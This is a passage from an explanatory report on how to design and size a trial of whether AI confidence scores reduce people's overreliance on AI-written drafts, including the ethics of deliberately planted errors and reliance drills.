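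The company should also keep the same version of the AI for all 16 weeks. Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes an algorithm that recommends one decision and doesn't change. They note that language models break these assumptions, because the models write free text that depends on the user's prompt and can adapt to that user over time. Keeping the drafts simple and the AI's memory switched off would bring the trial closer to these assumptions.

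### How many people it would take

If each person faces one wrong draft, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong drafts accepted in the two groups. The figure 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance. Applied to the example, the formula gives:

| Comparison | Rates | People per group |
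|---|---|---|
| Real score and no score, week 1 | 30% and 40% | 350 |
| Placebo and no score, week 1 | 36% and 40% | 2,300 |
| Real score and no score, week 16 | 34% and 40% | 1,000 |
| Real score throughout and first shown in week 16 | 34% and 31% | 3,800 |
| Score removed and no score, week 16 | 38% and 40% | 9,300 |

Detecting the effect that remains after the score disappears takes more than 25 times as many people as detecting the initial effect. This may be one reason so many researchers have studied only the initial effect.

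Giving each person several wrong drafts reduces the number of people, but by less than one might expect, because people are fairly consistent. Someone who checks one draft will probably check the next. With m wrong drafts each, and a correlation of ρ between the same person's decisions, the trial needs

people per group = n × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] ÷ m

If each person gets ten wrong drafts and the correlation is 0.2, the number of people needed per group falls from 9,300 to about 2,600, or 13,000 across the five groups. If the correlation is 0.5, it falls only to about 5,100 per group. The higher correlation is possible, since most people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment checked either everything or nothing. A trial this large would need several employers, or a company that already has millions of users.

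Most trials have been far smaller. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, the medians were 89 people per trial and 28 decisions per person, and three quarters of the trials took place in a lab or used invented cases. Suppose a trial of that size had two groups, a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong and the correlation was 0.2. It could reliably detect a fall in overreliance from 40% to about 25%, but would probably miss a smaller fall.

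The trial must also show that the score doesn't make people reject right drafts. If staff accept 90% of right drafts, ruling out a fall of 3 percentage points takes about 1,570 people per group, with one right draft each. This is easier than it looks because right drafts are plentiful.

### The ethics of planted errors

Planting known errors in drafts would take far less checking than waiting for the AI to make mistakes. Waiting would avoid deception, but if the AI is wrong on 5% of drafts, experts would have to check about 200 drafts to find ten wrong ones for each person, or about 520,000 for the 2,600 people in each group. Many experiments already plant errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* used three drafts with planted errors and two without, so it could measure both overreliance and underreliance.

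Planted errors have to be realistic. If someone edits a mistake into a sound draft, the AI's confidence score for the original may not fit the altered version. The trial could instead reuse drafts containing the AI's own mistakes, with their original scores. Planted errors must also be rare enough not to change how reliable the AI is. Ten planted errors among 200 drafts would double an error rate of 5%, and staff would be right to trust the AI less.

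In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose planting errors at work as a regular safety exercise. In one of their examples, an AI that drafts doctors' emails to patients puts a small medical mistake into one email in a thousand. The system stops the doctor from sending that email, and doctors can suspend the exercise in an emergency. For some work, such as the command of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues think such drills should be run only in a training environment.

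Hunter and colleagues also warn that drills may make staff anxious about being tricked, or lead them to reject good advice or turn to unmonitored outside AI tools. They recommend explaining the purpose to staff after each drill and watching for damage to morale. They have not shown that drills work, but they propose a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether one or two drills reduce overreliance without causing underreliance.

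Telling employees about each planted error soon after they miss it would create a problem for the 16-week trial, because that feedback could itself change how much they rely on the AI. The trial could instead block the flawed replies without comment and explain the errors at the end. But an employee might remember a false fact and repeat it to a customer on the phone. The planted errors should therefore be ones that could do little harm, such as a wrong delivery time for a cheap product, and never a wrong instruction about a gas appliance.

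Jones and colleagues' procedure is a reasonable minimum. Their consent form told students that the study involved some deception, and afterwards the researchers explained what they had done and gave each student the correct answers. The explanation was necessary because, although students recognised that the unhelpful model was often wrong, they thought it almost equally likely that the errors were accidental and that someone had told the model to mislead them. Employees have more to lose than students, so managers should not see individual results, and refusing to take part should carry no penalty.

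### What companies can measure now

Without waiting for such a trial, any AI company that shows source links or confidence scores could hide them from a small random share of users for several months. This would show whether the indicator changes how often people open sources, edit answers or ask follow-up questions, and it wouldn't require planted errors.

To test whether people accept fewer wrong answers, the company could have experts check a random sample of past answers and then look up what users did with them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several measures that fit this approach. One is edit distance, which measures how much the user's final version differs from the AI's text. If a user sends a wrong draft unchanged, she has accepted the error. Another is a curve showing how often people rely on answers at each level of correctness. A useful indicator should lower the curve for wrong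 answers and leave it high for right ones.

Programming tools are a good place to start because they often record whether the user accepted a suggestion, and automated tests can later reveal many of the errors. General chatbots are harder to study because the company can't see whether someone believed an answer. When a question has no right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend asking users days or weeks later whether they achieved what they wanted. That can show whether the advice served them well, but it measures overreliance much less directly.
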